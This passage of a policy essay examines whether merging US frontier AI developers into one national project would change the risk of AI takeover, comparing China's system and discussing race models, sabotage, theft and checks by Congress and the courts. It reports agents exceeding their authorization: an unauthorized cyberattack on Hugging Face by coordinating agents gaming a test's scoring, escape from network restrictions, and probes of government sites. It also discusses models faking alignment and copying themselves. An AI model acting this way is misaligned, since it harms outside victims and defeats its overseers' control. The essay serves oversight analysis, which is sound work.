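The party can change these arrangements quickly, and has done so before. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods: rapid investment with few rules until 2020, a crackdown until late 2022, looser control to help the economy, and an unsettled period after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. No company, court or legislature could force the leadership to change course in any of these periods, although economic trouble did. The independence of Chinese developers is therefore less secure than it looks. They count as many only because each now chooses its own models, and the party could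 give one office the power to choose for all of them.

### What outsiders can check

China checks AI services more systematically than the United States does, but mainly for the state's own purposes. Companies must file public generative AI services with the cyberspace authorities if the services could shape opinion or mobilize people. Companies had completed this process for 796 services by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. A Chinese safety standard, translated by CSET, supports the filing and testing of these services. A model that gives acceptable answers about politics could presumably pass these checks while hiding its abilities from its developers. The filing rules also don't cover systems that a company never offers to the public, including any it uses only to help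 build the next model.

China has no obvious second body to inspect frontier models. It has an AI safety association, but the Carnegie Endowment describes it as a coalition of existing institutes that represents the country abroad and advises the government. As of June 2025, it didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. The contrast with the United States is smaller now that the American testing centre has stopped publishing, though American journalists and members of Congress could ask why. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) finds that the global rules China promotes give little attention to anyone outside government, and the party also gives such groups little room at home.

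China is more open than the United States in one respect, because many of its best models have public weights. Foreign researchers and Chinese competitors can run the finished models and look for faults without permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assessed systems from seven Chinese developers and concluded that they could already contribute meaningfully to offensive hacking. Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's or OpenAI's leading models as freely.

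A finished model doesn't show what happened during its training, however. Very little is public about how thoroughly Chinese developers test for deception, whether they have held back a model for safety reasons, or what their unreleased systems have done. In 2026, American companies disclosed several cases of their models breaking out of test environments. Little comparable information has come out of China. Perhaps weaker models cause fewer such incidents, or the companies don't look for them, or someone told the companies to keep quiet. These explanations have very different implications for exposure, and outsiders can't currently tell which is right.

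### Two meanings of convergence

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the Chinese system as "managed pluralism." The term fits as long as it isn't taken to mean that Chinese society is pluralistic. China has several independent places where someone might discover that a model is misaligned, but few people could act on the discovery if the leadership objected. Having rival companies also does little to reduce the risk, raised by Harari, that an AI could gain control of a country by manipulating one ruler.

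China had many AI developers in 2026, so a single state project would make the United States less like China in that respect, although people who warn that the country is becoming like China may mean such a project. If Congress merged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but put the result under inspectors and a judge, as in the invented Selmar, the United States would have fewer frontier developers than before and might keep most of the checks that China lacks. But one company's staff could no longer discover another's mistakes, as they still can in China.

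The other meaning concerns the checks. The American companies could all stay separate and private but lose the power to refuse or expose an order, as in the fictional Norvia. The United States would then resemble China much more closely, even with the same number of developers. China could also change in only one of these ways. The party could merge its developers without giving up any power, or it could let courts and journalists challenge it while keeping as many developers as there are today.

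## How one national project changes the chance of an AI takeover

If the United States merged its frontier developers, it would have fewer of them than China, but that alone wouldn't change its exposure to an AI takeover. A takeover could begin because developers rushed and didn't test a system properly. It could also begin if someone stole a model's weights and ran the model less carefully than its makers did. Even developers who took their time and guarded the weights well might fail to notice that their system was misaligned.

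In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several. They find it unclear whether centralizing would raise or lower the risk of an AI takeover. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good overall, mainly because of the power it would give to people rather than because of takeover risk, and they say no one should be very confident that it would be good.

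### Haste

A company with three competitors risks falling behind whenever it stops for another safety test, and a merger would end that pressure from domestic rivals. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but think the benefit may be modest. Teams inside one project can still race each other. Companies also have some reasons to compete on safety. They can look for faults in a competitor's models, publish safety research to appear more responsible, or sell a safer product to customers who can tell the difference. A government could also regulate the companies so that none of them gained by skipping tests. It may therefore be fairer to compare a merged project with several well-regulated companies, which would race less than today's do.

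The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead has less reason to hurry. If pooling American chips lengthened the American lead, the United States could go faster at first and slow down later, when AI was passing human level and extra time for safety work would be most valuable. But China might pool its own chips in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also offset some of the merger's gains.

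Even a long lead reduces the risk only if someone is willing to use it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that centralized AI to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. A president who had told voters for two years that the country must win would have to explain why it was stopping while ahead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

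A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 1, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is as large as the advantage a team can get by dropping every precaution. When µ is much larger, dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

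Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team wants to change given what the others are doing. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives:

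*s* = µ/(*en*), and so the probability of disaster = 1 − µ/(*en*)

This holds when µ is smaller than *en*. Otherwise the teams take full precautions and the probability is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take bigger risks. As long as µ is below *en* − *e* + 1:

Probability of disaster = 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

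If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, again up to 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.6. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so it has no reason to take the extra risk. Averaging over all the possible leads gives, when µ is at least as large as *e*:

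Probability of disaster = 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ)

The table applies these formulas to four domestic companies with an enmity of 0.3 and to two states with an enmity of 0.9, with µ set to 1 in both cases. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| What the teams know | Four companies, enmity 0.3 | Two states, enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 44% |
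| Only their own capability | 58% | 65% |
| Everyone's capability | 45% | 63% |

The two states are more likely to cause a disaster in every row, even though there are half as many racers, because of their hostility. In the top row, four teams with an enmity of 0.9 would have a 72 percent chance of disaster, so having fewer teams does help if nothing else changes.

A merger would probably also change the level of enmity between the racers. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese project are racing, nobody knows any team's capability, and the enmity is 0.3. The model allows only one level of enmity, so this figure has to cover both mild commercial rivalry and the much sharper rivalry with China. The chance of disaster is 33 percent. Merging the American companies leaves two racers. If the enmity stayed at 0.3, the chance of disaster would fall to zero. If it rose to 0.6, the chance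 would be 17 percent. At 0.75 the chance would be the same as before the merger, and at 0.9 it would be 44 percent.

If enmity starts at 0.5, however, the five racers would have a 60 percent chance of disaster, while the two left after a merger would have at most a 50 percent chance, even if their enmity rose to 1. So people who think Washington and Beijing are already racing as bitterly as they can have less reason to worry that a merger would provoke China than people who think the race is still mostly commercial.

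The model also gives a rough test of whether a merger that lengthens the lead makes development safer. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level depends on the lead divided by the enmity, so a longer lead doesn't help if enmity grows by a larger proportion. For example, if a merger raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 and the enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

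The percentages mean little, because both figures in the top row would be zero if µ were 2 instead of 1. In the model, all danger also comes from a team's choices, so a team with no rivals would take full precautions and never cause a disaster. A real monopoly could take every precaution it knew about and still miss a fault.

Inspection can be compatible with the finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. The harmful information is about who is ahead, and an inspector could tell every developer how an AI model had deceived its testers without saying how powerful the model was. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust, and in their model anything that lowers enmity makes a disaster less likely.

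### Provoking the rival

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine how much hostility a national project would cause. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. These beliefs motivate a race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that racing would be extremely dangerous if both were true.

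A decisive advantage would have to include the power to defeat another country's nuclear deterrent. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack it before it was finished. They could use hackers or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. The United States could try to protect its lead with extreme secrecy, since the project would gain little if Chinese spies could steal the research and help China keep up. But if the secrecy worked, China would have more reason to use force.

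Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not risk a war to stop an American superintelligence project. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

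The same beliefs also imply that misalignment is more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. AI would probably also have to improve extremely fast for one country to get so far ahead before others caught up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same, so even imperfect inspections could give it enough confidence to hold back.

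That conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A government that believed its scientists could control superintelligence, and that China would back down, might well put the value that high. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't, so concern for national survival leads them to go ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments hold only if leaders take the danger of losing control seriously.

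*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that a rival would respond to a Manhattan Project for AI with sabotage. It describes the project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. The compound would be visible to satellites and within reach of missiles. The paper argues that China would not wait for the United States either to dominate it or to lose control of the AI.

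China could begin by spying on the project's messages and then secretly interfere with its training, so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply with malware and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The United States could do the same to China. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. Moving the computers underground wouldn't solve the problem, because spies and hackers could still get in. Construction could also take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars.

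If the threat worked, it would lower the risk of a takeover, because neither country would dare to start the very fast, automated research that Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably end in a loss of control. But it could fail in ways that raise the risk. A government that expected an attack might rush to finish before it came. Secret sabotage could also make misalignment harder to recognize. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so engineers who found strange behaviour in a model might blame Chinese hackers for their own mistake, or blame themselves for sabotage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

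All of this also applies without a merged project. If Beijing feared superintelligence enough to sabotage it, a private company about to build it would be just as frightening as a government agency. But a national project would also be a clear sign to China that the American state wants the technology for itself. How China would respond is unknown.

### Time to stop

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make one of the strongest cases for a merger, although they oppose a national race. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI is likely to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development. They agree that centralizing could extend the American lead and give the project more time. They also point out that a halt would be simpler with fewer developers, because fewer people would have to agree to it. If the project's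 leaders decided that their plan was too dangerous, they could assign staff to work out how to enforce a worldwide halt.

A merger would provide this advantage, but it isn't the only way to get it. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's newest models offline within hours, without owning the company. If Congress gave it clear authority to stop training as well as exports, the government might be able to stop four companies with four orders. The main benefit of a single project would be easier monitoring, because officials would have fewer data centres to check if they suspected that someone was ignoring an order.

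A project that is easy to stop may still continue, because the people with the power to halt it would often be the ones who started it and promised it would succeed. Barnett and Scher list this problem among their open research questions, noting that the people in charge might have to give up their own power. They want the project to decide in advance which warning signs should lead to a halt and who has the authority to order one.

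They rate the risk of losing control as high both for a national project and for the present arrangement of private companies with little regulation. They rate the national project as better on misuse by terrorists but worse on war and the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. So even people who fear a takeover more than almost anything else, and who value the ability to stop, don't claim that a merger alone would make a takeover less likely. Only their preferred plan, an international system for halting AI development, gets a low rating for loss of control.

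### Theft

Gladstone AI gave the theft of model weights as a reason for state involvement. A thief who copied the weights of a powerful model might remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring it for signs of misalignment. Theft could also make a country hurry more, because once a rival had copied its best system, it would no longer have a lead that gave it time to work on safety.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would probably be harder to steal from, because fewer security systems could fail and the government would provide its best protection. But the project would also be a more valuable target, and foreign spies might start trying sooner, before all the defences were ready. It might also be no easier to guard, since the risk grows with the number of buildings and employees as well as the number of companies. A very large project could therefore give spies more ways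 in than several small ones.

Suppose each of four companies has a 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is about 34 percent. A merged project with the same 10 percent chance would be much safer. But if its importance attracted attacks that raised the chance to 35 percent, merging would no longer reduce the risk.

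Whether centralizing protects models from theft may depend on the thief. Better security would stop many criminals and small states, and they might not be able to try much harder than they already do. China has more resources, and a merger would give it a stronger motive to steal models. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralizing to do more to keep dangerous models away from terrorists than from China. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies or require them to protect themselves.

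Good security could also help contain the AI itself. Barnett and Scher compare a misaligned system to an employee who is secretly working against the organization. Strict limits on what can leave the building would make it harder for such a system to copy itself to other computers. This is a strong reason to protect the weights wherever they are. But strong security conflicts with the hope that rivals will deter each other through sabotage. For that to work, Barnett and Scher observe, security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists, yet weak enough for China and the United States to see and damage each other's projects. A single site with the best possible security might prevent this kind of deterrence.

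### Failure to notice

Suppose, again for illustration, that four companies use similar methods and that all of their models have the same hidden flaw. Each company has a 40 percent chance of finding it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one finds it is 87 percent, compared with 40 percent for a single project no better at finding flaws than one of the companies. But the chance that at least one company misses it is over 97 percent, compared with 60 percent for the single project.

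Which of these matters more depends on whether the company that finds the flaw warns the others and they listen. If so, having four developers is a great advantage. If the company keeps quiet to protect its reputation or trade secrets, up to three others may release a dangerous model. A merged project wouldn't have that problem, since its leaders could fix every copy at once. It could also have four teams search for flaws, and if they were as independent as the four companies, it would have the same 87 percent chance of finding this one. But the teams would probably share tools, assumptions and management, which would lower that chance.

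Haste makes all of this worse. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to use AI systems as researchers to speed up its work while its staff still know little about how to control them. An advanced system might convincingly pretend to be aligned. Recognizing and fixing this takes time, so a racing project will tend to solve only the easiest safety problems. Barnett and Scher are criticizing the speed, and they don't claim that a slow national project would have the same difficulty. The same criticism would apply to a private company moving just as fast.

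Hadshar and Davidson worry about the loss of outside experts. If one project employs nearly everyone who can build and test a frontier model, few people elsewhere will have both the skill and the motive to expose its mistakes. Their main example is a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency in an AI system to serve a small group of people. A secret loyalty is a tool for a human coup rather than an AI takeover, but the experts who could find one are largely those who could find misalignment.

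### Why they worry more about people

Hadshar and Davidson don't expect a merger to significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Their best guess is that China would speed up, and that regulation could deal with most of the damage from competition between Western companies. They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with similar AI and no commercial need to sell its best systems, and it would work very closely with the government. A small group inside it could then have a much better chance of seizing permanent control.

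They considered ways to prevent this, such as letting private companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or banning the project from political lobbying, but they doubt that such rules would last. A company shares its technology because it would otherwise lose customers, whereas a monopoly would do so only because the rules required it, and its leaders might ignore the rules once they had enough power. Katzke and Futerman similarly fear that the more decisive a military advantage superintelligence gave the United States over other countries, the more decisive an advantage the people controlling it would have over everyone else in the country.

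This preference partly reflects how likely they think an AI takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. They acknowledge that if the chance were higher, the danger from AI could outweigh the danger from people. Barnett and Scher are also less sure that having several companies would spread power widely. They expect AI to make the economy much more unequal even with many developers, and a would-be dictator could use extortion in either case.

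Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A national project could do only the first stage of training and safety tests, and be required to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The second arrangement would keep the independent experts and let the central body slow every company down. But that body would be as obvious a target for manipulation as the commission in Sanders's bill.

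### Slowing down without merging

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is based partly on their belief that racing can be reduced while the companies remain separate. In the summer of 2026, two of the leading companies slowed down, at least for a while.

In July OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had probably carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its statement *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training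 for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized tasks in internal tests.

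These pauses count against the idea that a company can never delay alone without falling too far behind. OpenAI stopped even though it had powerful competitors and no merger to protect it. Its August pause doesn't seem to have set it back much, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after restarting its largest run. But each pause came after something had gone wrong. Stopping after a public break-in is easier than stopping because a researcher is uneasy about a test result. The two-week pause was also much shorter than the three-month delay Aschenbrenner had in mind.

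The competitors didn't wait, either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced a new frontier model on September 30. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict, since a team with a small lead chooses a lower level of safety.

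On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

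The promise that two companies made covers inspection but not how fast they develop models. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a dangerous model earlier and might make each company less suspicious that the other was cutting corners, but they can't make a competitor wait. That would require the second part of Amodei's plan, which asks companies to agree on a pace. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.

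The government could help with this without merging the companies. The Defense Production Act already lets competitors cooperate under official supervision in some circumstances, and Congress could pass a law that covered AI explicitly. Congress could also require every developer to pause when any of them found a particular kind of dangerous behaviour, so that a company wouldn't fall behind its competitors by reporting a problem first. But in September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". An administration with that view probably wouldn't make the companies pause, and it would be no more likely to slow down its own national project.

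## Which democratic checks would survive inside a single project

If a president wanted a national project to move as fast as possible, it would slow down only if someone else could make it. In the United States, that job would fall to the institutions on Harari's list of obstacles: Congress, the courts, the states, the press, companies and non-governmental organizations. A critic of centralization could argue that a secret project would get past all of them at once:

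1. Democracies are less exposed to an AI takeover than autocracies because they have independent centres of power that can see what is going on and refuse to take part.
2. Pressure for national security leads a democracy to merge its frontier AI work and classify it.
3. No independent centre can see into a merged, secret project or refuse its orders.
4. Therefore, a democracy with such a project is as exposed as an autocracy.

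Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a takeover would have two stages. The AI would first have to get past the people who build and test it, and then gain control of the rest of society. Secrecy hides the first stage from outsiders, but a governor or judge who has never heard of the project can still refuse a strange order from it. This helps less if their advisers rely on the same AI. The premises also cover only checks. An autocracy might be more careful than a democracy, or worse at guarding its model weights, so two countries with equally weak checks could still differ in their exposure to a takeover.

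Only half of the second premise has come true. After two years of pressure, the US government had not merged any developers by December 2026. Even without a merger, it had become more secretive. It was running classified tests of models' hacking skills, and its testing centre had stopped publishing.

### Who noticed first in 2026

The first premise depends on outsiders being able to see what is happening, and two incidents in the summer of 2026 give some evidence of whether they can.

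The first is the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, three days after it ended, but OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and should have had no way to contact one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published reports on the same day as METR.

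OpenAI had the agents on its own systems, yet the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it. Having the records evidently isn't enough if nobody reads them in time. The victim was a separate company with its own customers to protect, which gave it a reason to investigate and to go public.

A merger alone wouldn't remove that protection, because Hugging Face isn't a frontier developer and would still exist. Secrecy would do more damage, because officials could press the victim to keep quiet about a classified system, and METR's staff would need security clearances to read the agents' messages. Keeping the project off the internet would improve safety by making attacks on outsiders less likely. But if its agents spent a week attacking the project's own servers, there would be no outside victim to notice.

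OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident. In August it learned that an agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it told the government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later. The company may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had done, but in the meantime the people responsible for the portal may not have known that they needed to protect it.

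Critics of a secret national project can't fairly compare it with a fully transparent industry, because private developers also withhold bad news, and a competitive market gives them reasons to. Having separate companies helps when one of them sees the problem and gains by disclosing it, as Hugging Face did. When only the developer knows about a problem, someone needs the power to make it disclose the problem.

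In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI and Anthropic letters with 51 signatories demanding explanations (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI*). OpenAI received 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). But the Democrats were in the minority, and only the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, could get the executives to testify under oath.

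### What Congress could find out

Congress would almost certainly know that a national project existed if it had to fund the project, because an effort on the scale of Apollo would cost too much to hide in another budget. But Congress might not know much more than that. In 1943, Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about a huge plant in Washington state. The secretary of war told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter.

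Congress now has stronger rights to information, but the law still allows the executive to inform very few members. A president can sometimes limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress. For the most sensitive military programmes, the Pentagon can restrict briefings to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee.

Such briefings may not help much on a technical subject. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, briefed on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Because he couldn't consult his staff, he felt unable to evaluate the programme. A senator told that a secret model had passed its alignment tests would be in much the same position.

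Democrats will have more power to ask questions once they take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027. They won both in the November 3, 2026 election, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats Win Control Of Both Chambers Of Congress* (2026). Shortly after the vote, Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) reported that they were on track for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 House seats.

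Democrats in Congress don't agree on what to do about AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda, and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, backed her, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Scott Peters, a moderate Democrat, called the discussion so far "pretty devoid of fact", according to a Politico report cited in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026).

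Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI and strong requirements for outside evaluation. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen supported the committee, while Senator Ron Wyden wanted to see the specifics. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said it made no sense to take AI away from the existing committees, but he hoped the parties could agree on how to address catastrophic risk.

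The committees that handle security would be the most important ones for a secret project. Mark Warner, the incoming chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, is proposing a law that would make companies disclose AI risks (WVTF, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*, 2026). Jim Himes, who is expected to chair the House Intelligence Committee, asked a defense industry association in September to remind its members of their duty to answer Congress (National Law Review, *The Blue Tsunami*, 2026).

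Adam Smith, the expected head of House Armed Services, wants to bring back its subcommittee for oversight and investigations. Maggie Hassan, the expected chair of Senate Homeland Security, has advertised for a policy adviser on AI security and safety, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* (2026). Rockefeller had the right to a briefing but no expert he could take with him. Hiring an adviser may therefore be the most useful step, though it would help only if the rules let the adviser attend briefings.

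Most of these plans target private companies, which is reasonable because no national AGI project exists. They would be harder to carry out against the executive branch. Morrison Foerster warns that subpoenas are difficult to enforce, and officials can also say the answers are classified. New laws would also be difficult to pass, because overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Akin, *A Political Shakeup*, 2026). With 54 senators and about 250 representatives, the Democrats would need 13 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House.

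Congress would have more leverage through its control of spending. Trump can veto a spending bill, but he can't legally spend what Congress hasn't appropriated. Congress could therefore stop a project that runs on federal funds by withholding them. Withholding funds would do less to stop a project in which the companies pay for the data centres, as they were already doing in 2026, and the government supplies only orders and guards.

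The Nvidia affair suggests that members of the president's own party may join an investigation. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that after the board reinstated Jensen Huang, the Republicans Rick Crawford, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar said that the national security questions remained, and House committees kept their December 1 interview with him. However, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was no longer on the witness list for a Senate hearing two days later. Huang did appear, but WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that he did little to ease lawmakers' concerns. Congress had a public scandal to start from in that case, whereas a committee investigating a secret project might not know which questions to ask.

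### Courts, states, the press and the public

Courts can act only when someone brings a case. Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's claims about Claude because Anthropic sued and knew how its own model worked. If the government merged the developers, it might leave nobody with both that knowledge and a reason to sue.

Even a plaintiff with a good case may not get the evidence. In 1948 a military plane testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The air force refused to hand over the accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the families saw it about half a century later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and very little about the equipment. The government could withhold a report of a failed alignment test in the same way.

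Congress could involve judges from the start, as it did when it created a secret court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents. But that court usually hears only the government's side. A judge who had to approve a new AI model under the same procedure would need independent experts, or she would have to rely on what the project told her.

State governments would see some of the project's physical needs, such as electricity and water, but not the models. Bracy reports that Democrats also gained governorships, attorney general posts and state legislative chambers in November, and that some existing state laws could serve as templates for federal rules. Those laws can bind private developers, but if the work moved into a federal project, states would largely be unable to regulate it unless Congress let them. Governors would be more useful in the second stage of a takeover. They command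 the state police and, unless the president takes it over, the National Guard. They can also keep the project's AI out of their own agencies.

The press has stronger protection than its sources. Since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision on the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the government has found it very hard to stop a newspaper from publishing, but it can still prosecute the person who leaked. Newspapers may also choose to hold back a story. The New York Times delayed its report on the warrantless surveillance for about a year after the White House objected, and published it in December 2005, four years after the programme began.

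Other companies would still exist after a merger, but none would have a frontier model with which to check the project's claims. Chipmakers and power suppliers would know roughly how big the project was, and a company like Hugging Face might notice an attack. These companies could refuse to cooperate only until the government ordered them to. Engineers could slow the project if enough of them resigned, but that threat would also weaken if AI did most of the research.

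Campaign groups and independent researchers would depend on others for information. METR could study the Hugging Face attack because it could examine what the agents had written. A classified project could refuse METR access, and American freedom of information law lets agencies withhold classified records. These groups could still organize protests, support whistleblowers and explain leaked documents to the public.

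The third premise is therefore too strong. Congress would know something, journalists might learn more, and nearly everyone on Harari's list could refuse something once they knew. This differs greatly from China, where none of these institutions could force the leadership to act on what they learned. But in a secret American project, most of the checks would start working only after a leak, and they would be slow. The four years it took to expose a surveillance programme could be too long if the danger is an AI system that people can't switch off once it has spread.

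### Rules inside the project

The project could also have internal checks that work without a leak. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) uses expert interviews to propose seven safeguards for a project under direct US government control. She takes no position on whether the government should create one, and she largely excludes the danger of people using the project to concentrate power.

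The quickest safeguard is a right to stop work. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run through a designated colleague who has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. The staff could enforce the first hour of a halt themselves, but they would probably stop using the power if the first engineer to use it lost her security clearance a month later.

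The project would also need to get warnings to the right people. Teams would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president and the project's leaders through a system like CRITIC, which the United States set up for urgent intelligence in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to a panel outside their chain of command, and a representative could speak for those who wanted to stay anonymous.

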